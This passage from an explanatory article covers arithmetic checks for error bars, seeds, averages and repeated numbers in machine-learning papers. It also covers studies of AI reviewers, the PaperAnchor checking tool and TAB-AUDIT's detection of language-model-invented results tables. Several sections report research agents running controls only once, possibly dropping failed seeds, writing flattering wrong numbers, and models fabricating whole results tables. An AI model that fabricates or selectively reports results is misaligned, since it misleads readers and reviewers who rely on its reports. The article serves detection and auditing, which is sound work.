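| 95% confidence interval, using t | t / (nk) | 1.43 |

Suppose a paper reports 85.0 ± 0.2 from three runs on 100 questions. Before rounding, the 0.2 was between 0.15 and 0.25, which is too small for every row. Some authors divide the population standard deviation by √k to get a standard error, but the smallest nonzero value this can give is 0.27. Sampling error over the test items would be about 3.6. The reported result is therefore impossible under all of these conventions.

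The next possible values are also far apart. If the middle run beats the worst by a answers and the best run beats the worst by b, the sample standard deviation of three runs is

s = √((a² − ab + b²) / 3) / n

For 100 questions this gives 0, 0.58, 1.00, 1.15, 1.53, 1.73, 2.00 and 2.08 points, and so on. Only two of the ten one-decimal figures from 0.1 to 1.0 are possible (0.6 and 1.0), compared with four from 1.1 to 2.0 and six from 2.1 to 3.0. The check therefore works best on error bars that are too small, which are also the ones that make a result look more reliable than it is.

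On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the sample standard deviation of three single runs, rounded to one decimal, can't be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest nonzero value is 0.12 points, and every one-decimal figure is possible.

All this assumes that the model answers each question once per seed. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem, so each of their scores on the 60 AIME problems is based on 7,680 answers, and the smallest spread is less than a hundredth of a point. The bound doesn't apply to continuous measures such as the heat-equation errors.

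### Testing the mean and the spread together

A mean and a standard deviation can each be possible even when no single dataset could produce both. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) introduced a check for this in whole-number data. The mean has to pass GRIM, the standard deviation has to be possible for the sample size, and some set of whole numbers has to produce both.

Anaya listed the possible variances (squared standard deviations) for samples of up to 99 and found that their decimal parts repeat in a fixed pattern. Five whole numbers, for example, can have a population variance of 0.16 or 0.24, both of which round to 0.2. But a variance of 0.16 requires a mean ending in .2 or .8, and 0.24 requires one ending in .4 or .6. So a reported mean of 1.0 with a variance of 0.2 is inconsistent, even though each value is possible on its own.

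The simple repeating pattern doesn't exist for samples of two, three or four, which are common numbers of seeds. For these it is easier to work with the counts directly. Let T be the total number of correct answers over all k runs, and let s be the sample standard deviation measured in answers. The squares of the k separate counts must then add up to

T² / k + (k − 1)s²

That sum has to be a whole number, and it has to be odd if T is odd and even if T is even, because a whole number and its square are always both odd or both even.

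Take three runs on 100 questions with a mean of 85.0. The total must be 255, and 255² / 3 is 21,675.

- With ± 0.6, s is between 0.55 and 0.65, so the squares add up to between 21,675.6 and 21,675.8. There is no whole number in that range.
- With ± 1.2, the range is 21,677.6 to 21,678.1. It contains 21,678, but that is even and 255 is odd.
- With ± 1.0, the range contains 21,677, which is odd. The counts 84, 85 and 86 fit.

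Three runs on 100 questions can have a standard deviation of 0.58, but not with a mean of exactly 85.00. A standard deviation of 0.58 requires two runs with the same number of correct answers and a third that differs by one. The total is then never divisible by three, so the mean can't be a whole number.

Some impossible pairs pass this shortcut. A printed 85.0 ± 1.4 passes because 21,679 is in range and odd, but no three whole numbers sum to 255 and have squares that sum to 21,679. With three seeds, a checker should finish by listing the possible counts, which takes a few lines of code.

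The joint test can check figures that GRIM can't, such as those in the dataset B column of the invented results table. The baseline there scores 64.2 ± 0.2 over three runs on 500 examples. The mean fixes the total at 963 correct answers, an average of exactly 321 per run, so the smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.20 points with the sample formula and 0.16 with the population formula. If the table had printed 64.2 ± 0.1, the pair would fail for either kind of standard deviation but pass for a standard error, since 0.20 / √3 is 0.12. A checker therefore couldn't call it wrong without a caption saying what the ± meant.

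This check, too, is weaker on larger test sets. With three runs of 1,000 items each, a mean reported to one decimal place matches about three neighbouring totals of correct answers, and at least one of those totals will usually be consistent with the reported spread.

### Sampling error over the test items

A model that scores 70% on 198 questions has a sampling error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.033, or about 3.3 points. If a paper says its error bars show this sampling error, a reader can recalculate them from the scores and the size of the test set.

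Three runs on GPQA Diamond produce 594 answers, and putting 594 into the formula gives an error of 1.9 points. That is usually too small, because three answers to the same question aren't independent. If the model gets the same questions right in every run, the second and third runs add no information and the error is still 3.3 points. A reported ± 1.9 is arithmetically possible, but it suggests that each answer was counted as a separate question.

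Using the 3.3 points as a minimum for the spread across seeds would raise a lot of false alarms. Every seed is tested on the same questions, so an easy or hard set affects them all equally. For example, a model that solves the same 70% of the questions with every seed has no spread across seeds.

If the runs differ only in the random sampling of answers, the formula gives the maximum standard deviation across runs. When the model gets question i right with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation is √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n, which can't exceed √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the average of the pᵢ. A spread well above 3.3 points would mean that something else varied, most likely because the researchers retrained the model for each seed.

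"Well above" has to mean a wide margin, because three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the printed standard deviation will be at least 73% higher than the true one about one time in 20. It will be less than a quarter of the true one about as often, so one suspiciously small error bar isn't much evidence either.

Retraining with different seeds can show that sampling error over the test items badly understates the uncertainty in a result. Xu and colleagues calculated the ratio of problems their model lost to problems it gained through training. Resampling the problems from a single run gave an interval from 0.46 to 0.79. Three training seeds gave ratios from 0.55 to 1.53, a range about three times as wide.

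### Identical scores on every seed

An error bar of zero does not necessarily mean that a result was invented, although it looks suspicious because real experiments are noisy. Evidence for this comes from *The Implementation Lottery*, in which Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to implement the same research idea several times, to see how much the result depended on the particular program. The experiment covered 31 classification tasks on tabular data, and most programs that worked ran with three different seeds.

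In one group, 77 of 111 programs had exactly the same accuracy on all three seeds. In the other groups, 69% to 83% of programs did. These were real runs with recorded scores.

The methods explain much of this. The agents started from a form of gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees. The version they used sets aside random validation data only under some settings. Its automatic setting doesn't do this on smaller datasets, so the seed may have no effect there. Some programs used a support vector machine instead, and in the follow-up experiment none of these programs' results varied between seeds.

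Small test sets also hide variation between seeds. In the group with the 77 identical results, test sets had 53 to 643 examples, so two seeds could easily get different examples right and still tie. Ning and colleagues point out that equal accuracy doesn't establish equal predictions. Comparisons between programs are coarse for the same reason. In one typical case, twelve programs for the same idea scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on 160 examples, a difference of two correct answers.

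A reported standard deviation of zero is more surprising when the method's scores normally vary more between seeds. If the true standard deviation is σ correct answers, the chance that three scores are identical is roughly 0.09 / σ². For a standard deviation of three answers, that is about 1 in 100. One such cell in a large table is unremarkable, but a whole column of them would be implausible.

Language models' results usually vary between runs, even when researchers try to prevent it. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 problems, using a fixed seed and always taking the most likely next word. On the second run, the model failed nine problems it had previously solved and solved six it had previously failed, so its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The main cause was that the server processed requests in batches. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time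 cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4. Zhu and colleagues got identical averages from many fixed-seed runs, so the variation depends on the serving software as well as the model.

If a language model's score has zero spread across three runs, the authors should be able to say whether they changed the seed and whether the code used it. If both are true, the remaining possibility is that they averaged the same result file three times.

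#### Seeds that never finished

"Three seeds" may also describe the number of runs planned rather than the number that finished. In the follow-up experiment by Ning and colleagues, 948 programs in one group finished their first seed, so three seeds each would give 2,844 scores. They report seven time-outs on the extra seeds, which should leave 2,837 scores, and they report 2,837. In the other group, 951 programs with four time-outs should give 2,849 scores, which also matches the reported number.

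In their main analysis, Ning and colleagues gave each missing seed a fixed penalty score instead of leaving it out. This choice is reasonable and they disclose it, but a mean that includes a penalty no longer corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. A checker who assumed three complete runs would wrongly call the mean impossible.

### Controls with fewer runs than the method

The audit by Wang and colleagues includes 20 claims that people reviewed by hand. One came from EvoScientist, a research agent that had added Fourier features to a network for solving physics equations. It claimed that, over three seeds, the new method's mean error was 97.4860% lower than that of a control without Fourier features. The errors were 0.006899, 0.005162 and 0.005856 for the method and 0.237571 for the control.

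The agent had run the control only once. A reader who saw "three seeds" might assume three runs of both the control and the new method, but the claim gave that number only for the new method. The reviewers judged the claim supported after they found result files for two seeds that the automated audit had lacked. The claim isn't false, but the control's row could not have included a plus-minus figure for spread, because that requires more than one run.

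Recalculating the reduction from the printed errors gives 97.4861%, which differs from the claim in the last digit. Rounding explains the difference, because errors printed to six decimals leave the percentage uncertain by about 0.0002. The audit gives the full-precision figure as 97.4860468%.

One control run is probably enough here, because its error is 40 times the method's average error, but training can go badly wrong on a single seed. In another agent's work on the same topic, three seeds of one method gave errors of about 0.0025, 0.0362 and 0.0038, so the worst was about 14 times the best.

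A single control run isn't enough when the gap between a method and its control is small. An agent called InternAgent-1.5 ran a new traffic-forecasting method with three seeds and the control once. The method beat the control on all four error measures with the first seed and lost on all four with the other two. If the agent had stopped after one seed, its results table would have shown the method beating the control on every measure, and every number in the table would have been correct.

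The same system disclosed a similar gap elsewhere. It had tested a component with seeds 1 and 2 but had run the version without it only with seed 0. It wrote that it could not yet separate the component's effect from the seed's, and the reviewers agreed. The 20 claims are a selection, so they can't show how common lopsided comparisons are.

### Seeds scored on different problems

*Phantom Gains* is a study by human researchers who used a language model as a coding assistant, so it isn't evidence about papers by research agents, but it documents a mismatch that an agent could easily produce. Xu and colleagues scored their first seed on 1,163 mathematics problems and two more seeds on only 175 of those problems.

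For majority-vote training, the ratio of lost to gained problems was 0.61 on the first seed and 1.53 and 1.33 on the other two, so the method seemed to do more good than harm only on the first seed. The other two seeds were evaluated on a smaller set of 175 problems, which could have caused the difference. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated the first seed's ratio on those 175 problems. It was 0.55, with 11 problems lost and 20 gained, so the difference came from the seeds.

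The accuracy changes alongside these ratios are +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The first equals the change on all 1,163 problems, from 55.0% to 59.0%, so it probably still comes from the full set. A mean and standard deviation of the three would therefore mix two test sets.

Readers can detect such a mixture with arithmetic if the paper prints counts. On the full set, the first seed gained 145 problems and lost 88, a total of 233 changes, which can't come from 175 problems. Readers can't detect the mixture from the percentages alone, because each is based on 128 answers per problem.

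Leaving out a failed seed is harder still to detect. Xu and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning version of the method. After one round of training, its three seeds scored 20.8%, 0.0% and 29.5% on AIME. The second model had collapsed into endless repetition and never reached an answer. All three scores give 16.8 ± 15.2, while the two without the zero give 25.2 ± 6.2. Xu and colleagues report the collapse, but if an agent treated the zero as a crash and dropped it, the printed result would still be consistent, and a reader could find the missing seed only by checking the run files.

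### Impossible figures and open questions

Whether a result can be called impossible depends on how much the paper states. The impossible cases below assume that the model answered each of the n test items once per seed. The exception is a standard error larger than its mean, which is impossible whenever the values are non-negative.

| What the paper prints | Verdict | What to ask the authors |
|---|---|---|
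| A non-zero spread across seeds for a method with one run | Impossible | Where did the figure come from? |
| A non-zero spread below the minimum for every convention | Impossible | Are n and the number of seeds right? |
| A mean and a spread that no set of counts can produce | Impossible if the paper names the convention, otherwise open | Is this a standard deviation or a standard error? |
| A standard error larger than the mean of non-negative values | Impossible | Is it really a standard deviation? |
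| A spread of exactly zero | Possible, and common for some methods | Did the seed change anything? |
| A "seed" error bar that equals √(p(1 − p) / n) in every row | Possible in one row, implausible in all | Is this sampling error over the test items? |
| Three seeds for the method and one for the control | Possible | Can you run the control again? |
| Seeds scored on different test items | Possible | What are the scores on the shared items? |

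## Averages, gains and repeated numbers that disagree within a paper

Authors calculate or copy many numbers in a machine-learning paper from other numbers in the same paper. The average column comes from the cells beside it, a stated gain comes from two rows, and the abstract repeats a result from one of the tables. Readers can check these numbers without knowing the size of the test set or the number of seeds. They only have to work out how much disagreement rounding allows.

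### Averages and totals

If a method scores 71.2, 64.8, 80.3 and 55.1 on four datasets, the average of these printed scores is 67.85. Rounding can explain a printed average of 67.8 or 67.9, but not 68.9.

Rounding the scores to one decimal can move their average by at most 0.05, however many columns there are, because the average of several rounding errors can't be larger than the largest of them. Rounding the average itself to one decimal can add another 0.05, so the printed average must be within 0.1 of the average of the printed scores. In practice, most of the rounding errors in the scores cancel. With 20 columns, the exact average is almost always within 0.02 of the average of the printed scores, so a printed average that is off by 0.09 is possible but implausible.

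The check misses small errors. If a typing error changes one of four scores by 0.2, the average moves by only 0.05, which rounding can hide.

Rounding errors can add up in a total. Six percentages rounded to one decimal place can sum to anything from 99.7 to 100.3. Counts aren't rounded, so the sizes of separate subgroups must add up to the total exactly.

### Gains and percentage changes

If accuracy rises from 40.1% to 42.3%, the gain is 2.2 percentage points, and rounding allows a printed gain of 2.1, 2.2 or 2.3. The relative gain divides this difference by the old score:

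relative gain = (new − old) / old

When scores of 40.1 and 42.3 are rounded to one decimal place, the relative gain is smallest if the exact old score is as high as rounding allows and the exact new score is as low as it allows. That gives (42.25 − 40.15) / 40.15, or 5.2%. The opposite case gives (42.35 − 40.05) / 40.05, or 5.7%. Any reported gain from 5.2% to 5.7% is therefore consistent with the two scores.

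Authors who divide by the new score by mistake get 2.2 / 42.3, or 5.2%, instead of 2.2 / 40.1, or 5.5%, so a checker who recomputes the gain can catch this error. Others may report the 3.7% relative reduction in the error rate, which falls from 59.9% to 57.7%. These figures all describe the same improvement, and a checker has to find out which one the authors meant.

The check is weak for small gains. A rise from 40.1 to 40.3 could be a relative gain of anything from 0.2% to 0.7%.

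In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to count mistakes in published AI papers. They report that the average number per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55.3%. Because the averages are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from 51.9% to 58.7%, so the reported figure passes the check. The rounded averages also give 55.3%, and if the researchers calculated the increase from those, its last digit is not meaningful.

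Average gains can be ambiguous too. If one score rises from 10 to 15 and another from 80 to 84, the relative gains are 50% and 5%, which average 27.5%. But the average score rises from 45 to 49.5, a gain of 10%. Either figure could be correct, depending on the paper's definition of average gain.

### Numbers that appear more than once

Two printed versions of a number agree if some exact value rounds to both. For example, 68% in an abstract agrees with 67.9% in a table, but not with 67.4%. Settings should match exactly. One paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

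Outdated numbers are a common cause of such conflicts. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects inconsistencies from real papers to test whether AI models can recognise them. Its main text describes 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers, with 192 of the inconsistencies suitable for a matching task. Where the appendix describes that task, it gives 262 inconsistencies from 242 papers, with 135 suitable.

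The smaller numbers probably come from an earlier version of the collection, and a granularity check supports this. The appendix also reports 15 accuracy scores from an experiment on image resolution. All 15 match a whole number of right answers out of 262, but seven are impossible with 384 questions. This explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 69.5% in that experiment and 65.9% in the main results, on what seems to be the same test.

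Percentages sometimes have the wrong denominator. Selch and colleagues write that 29 papers, or 7.6%, had more than one inconsistency, but 29 is 8.2% of the 353 papers and 7.6% of the 384 inconsistencies. Bianchi and colleagues write in their abstract that their program can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. In the body of the paper, they report that it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes and that 157 of those fixes were right, which is 75.8% of the proposed fixes but 65.4% of the confirmed mistakes.

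Software that checks numbers can create conflicts as well. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent with a program that blanks any table entry it can't trace to a measured value. In one paper, the program blanked a standard deviation in a table, but the text still gave it as 0.0002. The program also mishandled thousands separators, turning 13,365,000 into "13,---,000". It blanked 24 correct values in a single paper this way before the researchers fixed the bug.

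### Correct averages that look wrong

The main results table in *PRISMM-Bench* lists seven accuracy scores and an average for each of 21 models. The seven scores for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting average 55.1%, but the table gives 53.9%. In total, 19 of the 21 rows fail a check that uses simple averages.

The mismatch has a harmless cause. Six of the scores come from 384 questions each and the seventh from 192, so the researchers gave the seventh half the weight. With these weights, 20 of the 21 averages are correct to within rounding. Bianchi and colleagues also use a weighted average. They found 4.49, 4.68 and 5.28 mistakes per paper at three venues, and 4.66 overall. The overall figure is lower than the simple average of 4.82 because the first venue supplied 1,600 of the 2,500 papers.

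The row that still fails in *PRISMM-Bench* is for the model InternVL3.5 38B. Its weighted average should be 40.1% or 40.2%, but the table has 39.8%. Its score of 50.9% on the 192 questions is also impossible, because 97 right answers give 50.5% and 98 give 51.0%. The printed average would require 89 or 90 right answers. Both numbers would fit if the model gave only 175 usable answers, 89 of them right, and the researchers left the other 17 questions out of the score but counted them as wrong in the average. This is a guess, and the result files would show whether it is correct.

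Other innocent causes are worth ruling out before calling a number wrong:

- **Missing cells.** A method that failed on one dataset may have an average over the rest, which isn't comparable with the other rows.
- **Rounding at the end.** Authors who subtract unrounded scores can correctly print a gain of 2.3 next to scores that differ by 2.2.
- **A different baseline row.** The text may compare the new method with the strongest baseline, while the reader compares it with the first one in the table.
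- **Overlapping subgroups.** If an example can belong to two categories, the category counts add up to more than the total.

A table with no conflicts may still be wrong, because authors can copy a value from the wrong run into both the text and the table. Invented tables may be easier to catch, since *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) found weaker arithmetic links between neighbouring values in AI-fabricated tables than in human ones.

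### How often papers contradict themselves

Selch and colleagues found their 384 inconsistencies through public peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. They wanted errors that were still in the available PDFs, so they only used reviews of rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied to the reviewers. This left 18,009 of about 120,000 reviews. A language model picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies, and one of the researchers checked them in the papers, discarding matters of opinion, minor typing errors and anything that required deep expertise.

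Because of this selection, the collection can't be used to estimate an error rate. However, Selch and colleagues report that reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency in 17.0% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2025. This rate excludes inconsistencies the reviewers missed, and it isn't limited to numerical ones. In the collection, almost half of the inconsistencies were within a figure or between a figure and the text.

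Bianchi and colleagues randomly sampled 1,600 papers from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in each paper, then used it again to remove suspected false alarms. This process found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. More than half were in mathematics, and only 9.3%, or about 0.43 per paper, were in tables or figures. The table and figure category includes wrong calculations, faulty captions and conflicts between a table and the text.

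The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure what the program missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-written. It found 60% of them overall and 61.9% of those in tables and figures. Adjusting the 0.43 for both rates gives about 0.6 real mistakes per paper in tables and figures. The estimate is rough because the hand-checked papers all had at least one mistake that the program classified as substantive, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

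Some errors appear only when someone reruns the code. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes Artisan, a program that writes scripts to reproduce published tables from the authors' code and data. It led to the discovery of 20 conflicts between tables and code output in 13 software engineering papers, 57% of the papers studied. Four of the conflicts were rounding errors. All 13 papers had a badge from a major conference certifying that their code and data were reusable.

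### How well models detect the conflicts

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 45 numerical errors in 15 machine-learning papers from July 2026. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number whose second decimal differed between the abstract and the body, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers gave three models either one sentence asking for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions.

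| Model | Found with one sentence (of 45) | Found with detailed instructions (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 26 |

Two small open models built for reviewing papers did much worse. One found one of the errors and the other found two. A report from an AI reviewer that lists no errors therefore means little unless the reader knows which model wrote it and what its instructions were.

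Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer called Skepthical, which leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code. It works in four steps:

1. Two language models from different companies separately list the numerical statements in the paper, each with an exact quotation.
2. A program keeps only the statements on which both models agree.
3. A third model reads each quotation without seeing the extracted number and states which number is there. If it gives a different one, the program drops the statement.
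4. Python code does the calculation. It has a fixed function for each of eleven kinds of check, including row totals, column totals, ratios, differences, percentages that should add up to 100 and values repeated in the abstract and body.

Another language model then reads the whole paper for conflicts that the fixed checks missed. Skepthical found 41 of the 45 errors, the same number as GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions. Its advantage is that readers can inspect and rerun the calculations.

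Skepthical also raised fewer false alarms. On the unaltered machine-learning papers, 4.0% of its criticisms were clearly false, compared with 11.5% to 22.7% for the three single models with detailed instructions. These rates cover all kinds of criticism, and mathematical criticisms were the least reliable.

Older models were much worse at finding contradictory numbers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL detected 1% to 3% of numerical contradictions and Pixtral-Large 20% to 36%, depending on whether they also saw the figures. On the multiple-choice questions in *PRISMM-Bench*, where guessing would score 25%, the 21 models' average scores ranged from 27.8% to 53.9%.

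A model can also flag an error that isn't in the paper. Bianchi and colleagues' program flagged a correct formula because the text-recognition software had dropped a square root sign. A lost decimal point or minus sign in a table could cause the same kind of false alarm, so a checker should compare every number that fails a check with the original PDF.

### Reviews that quote wrong numbers

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, tested how much wrong numbers affect a model's assessment of a paper. They took 60 AI papers posted since September 2026, too recent to be in the reviewing models' training data. Each paper stated at least five results in its text that also appeared elsewhere in the paper. Nguyen and Bagci changed one or five of these numbers, usually by 2 to 4 points, so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. In other versions, they deleted the same five numbers or removed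 all the experiments and tables.

Three Claude models wrote 1,374 reviews of these papers, nearly all with a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the average drop from the unaltered paper's score.

| Change to the paper | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number wrong | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Five numbers wrong | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| The same five deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
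| No experiments or tables | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Typical gap between two reviews of the same unaltered paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

When five numbers were wrong, more than 90% of reviews from each model quoted at least one of them. Yet the scores fell by at most about 3 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, that is less than the usual gap between two reviews of an unaltered paper.

Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the models detect the errors but barely lower their scores. The evidence for detection is weaker than it looks, because a review that merely repeated a wrong result in its summary also counted as quoting it. A pilot study offers better evidence that the models can detect such errors. When a model was shown the original and altered papers side by side, it preferred the original in 88% to 94% of comparisons.

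Nguyen and Bagci's preregistered test, whose rules they fixed before running any reviews, was inconclusive. It checked whether five wrong numbers lowered a paper's score as much as five deleted ones, to within 3 points. A model's result would count only if removing all the evidence lowered the scores it gave by at least 10 points, which would show that those scores depended on evidence at all. Opus met the 3-point condition, but none of the models met the 10-point one. Haiku gave papers almost the same score with or without experiments, so its small reaction to wrong numbers is weak evidence of how it treats wrong numbers in particular.

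In the detailed results, Haiku's drops of 2.63 and 0.81 differ by 1.82, but the paper gives the difference as 1.91. The mismatch is harmless because some reviews were unusable, which left each comparison with a slightly different set of 57 to 60 papers.

### Checking each number as the agent writes it

Nguyen and Bagci's own tool, also called PaperAnchor, checks numbers while an AI agent is writing. It needs the experiment's data as well as the paper. For every number, the agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of Python that calculate the value from the raw data. The tool reruns the recipe and accepts the printed number if the result falls within that number's rounding interval. The recipe must read data files that haven't changed since the session began, and it may not round the result or contain the printed number.

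To find out when the check should run, the researchers planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers based on eight real research projects. Ninety-six of the errors made the paper's own method look 6% to 13% better, and the other 42 changed the last digit of a number. A Sonnet agent then revised each draft in response to a review.

| How the check ran | Errors left (of 138) | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
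| No check | 74 | 7.1 |
| The agent could run it if it chose to | 71 | 6.6 |
| No check, but random refusals of edits | 65 | 16.5 |
| A separate Opus audit at the end | 3 | 14.0 |
| Automatically, with a message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatically, refusing edits that failed | 0 | 19.9 |
| Automatically, with the program filling in the numbers | 0 | 7.8 |

All three automatic versions removed every planted error, but offering the check as an option made almost no difference. The random refusals show that slowing the agent down isn't enough. The audit also did well, but its turn count excludes the auditor's own work, and it led the agent to change 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes. Most of these changes came from one disagreement about which models to count.

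Other agents left a smaller share of errors when offered the check. Haiku left 20 of the 138 errors, and Opus left none of the 46 in its smaller test. Both took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet, and Nguyen and Bagci didn't test them without the check, so the offer may not be why they left fewer. With automatic messages, neither left any errors. Sonnet also corrected all 96 flattering errors when it was instructed not to weaken the paper's headline results.

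The planted errors were an easy case because each affected a number that already had a correct recipe for calculating it. A harder test used 300 numbers that agents had added while revising papers. People recalculated 122 of these from the raw data and found 16 errors. In one, an agent had reported 48 successes in 200 attempts as 48 percentage points instead of 24. In another, an agent had rounded −3.05% to −3.0%.

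PaperAnchor caught 14 of the 16. It missed the other two because the recipes calculated slightly different quantities from those the text described. One recipe counted 14 data series, including two variants of existing ones, but the text referred to 12 distinct series. The tool also flagged 24 of 193 numbers that two model audits had judged correct, often because the recipe calculated the wrong quantity or read a notes file instead of the data.

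## Results tables invented by a language model

Most of the papers discussed so far describe real experiments, with errors entering the numbers afterwards. A language model can also write a complete results table without any experiment. Invented numbers can be arithmetically consistent, so researchers have looked for statistical signs of invention. The most detailed attempt is *TAB-AUDIT*, published in March 2026, which trained a program to recognise papers with invented tables.

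### The invented papers

The researchers first built FabTab, a dataset of 1,215 recent human-written papers that report experiments in natural language processing and 1,173 papers written by language models. GPT-4o wrote 976 of the latter, and the newer GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197.

To make an invented paper, the researchers grouped recent real papers by topic and picked several from one line of research. They gave the model the abstracts and a template, and asked it to find a gap in the existing work, propose an idea and write the whole paper, including a results section with tables. The model received no data and ran no code, so it had to make up its results.

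One of the GPT-5.2 papers reports experiments that never took place. It proposes a way to help language models extract medical relations, such as which drug treats which problem, from English and Turkish clinical notes. It gives F1 scores of 0.916 for English and 0.899 for Turkish, running times in milliseconds, and results with each component removed, and it explains why the method supposedly helps more in Turkish.

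### Telling them apart by eye

Three doctoral students in computer science took a quiz with 25 real tables and 25 invented ones, shown in random order without the surrounding papers. They labelled each table "AI" or "human", and their answers gave an AUC of 0.6608.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented table looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

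The quiz result also passes a granularity check. There are 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of an invented and a real table, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC must be a multiple of 1/1,250. The reported 0.6608 is exactly 413/625. The researchers probably scored each table by the number of students who voted "AI". If they had pooled the 150 separate answers, the AUC would have been a multiple of 1/150, and the nearest possible values are 0.6600 and 0.6667.

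With so few tables, the AUC is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. The students probably did a little better than guessing, but judging by eye is not a reliable way to catch an invented table.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, go further and argue that looking at a table can't separate real results from fabricated ones. They print two tables of scores for models that classify the sentiment of a text, and ask the reader which is real:

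| Model | Table A: accuracy | Table A: F1 | Table B: accuracy | Table B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 91.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 93.2 | 93.0 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| Ours | 94.7 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 87.0 |

Neither table is real, so although this is a good trick, it doesn't test anyone's ability to recognise a real one.

### Tidy numbers

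Two studies give some reason to expect invented numbers to look odd. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to produce random numbers from 15 standard distributions. The median pass rate on statistical tests was 7% when a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one response, and 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution when the numbers came from 1,000 separate requests. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that language models write small digits too often, which matches a skew in their training text.

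Neither study looked at results tables, and a simple count of first digits wouldn't work well on them. Most accuracies in a typical table lie between 60% and 99%, so few start with a small digit, whether they are real or invented.

*TAB-AUDIT* measures broader patterns. These are the averages for human tables and GPT-4o's tables:

| Pattern | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 49.7% | 23.5% |
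| Rows where one number is the percentage change between two others | 35.7% | 16.9% |
| Share of a table's numbers taken up by its most common value | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19.0% | 41.8% |
| Average number of decimal places | 1.59 | 0.99 |

Invented tables repeat values more often than real ones and have tidier trends. Their number of decimal places varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.57 across GPT-4o's tables and 1.05 across human ones. Real tables more often contain numbers calculated from other numbers, such as a gain over the baseline.

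These are differences between averages, and single tables vary widely. By this measure, Keita and Homan's table A looks invented because both columns rise with every row, while table B looks human because neither column does. A real author who lists the methods from weakest to strongest can easily produce a table like A.

Table width may explain part of the gap in the first two rows. A row of three numbers has three ways for one number to be the difference between two others, while a row of ten has 360, and some of those will fit by coincidence. If human tables are wider, they will seem to have more arithmetic links even if nobody calculated any of their numbers from the others.

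### Predictable headers and unpredictable digits

The feature that the researchers consider most important compares a table's numbers with its headers. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or, in this case, a single digit) and gives each token a probability before seeing it. If the n tokens had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

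perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 to three digits. The perplexity is 4.6, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as if each digit had 4.6 equally likely options.

The program calculates perplexity twice for each table, once for the digits alone and once for the title, headers and row labels with the numbers hidden. It then combines the two:

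mismatch = s(digit perplexity − header perplexity), where s(z) = sign(z) × log(1 + |z|)

The function s keeps the sign of the difference and shrinks large values. If the perplexity is 12 for the digits and 8 for the headers, the mismatch is log 5, or about 1.6.

The idea is that a language model can easily imitate headers, because its training data contains thousands of similar ones, but has no experiment to take numbers from. Invented tables should therefore have ordinary headers and unusual digits, and so a high mismatch.

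The evidence for this feature is weaker than its prominence suggests. Used alone, it separates GPT-4o's papers from human ones with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.79, depending on which language model calculates the perplexities. The perplexity of the headers alone reaches 0.84 to 0.85, and that of the digits alone reaches 0.86 to 0.89, so subtracting one from the other seems to lose information.

Features that describe only a table's shape, such as the number of rows and columns, are much simpler and beat all of these, with an AUC of 0.963. So the program can largely tell invented tables from real ones by recognising the kind of table GPT-4o tends to produce. The example in the paper has two rows and two columns of results. Table shape is useful for sorting the papers in FabTab, but a small table is not evidence of fraud, and anyone inventing results could ask the model for a larger one.

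### A newer model

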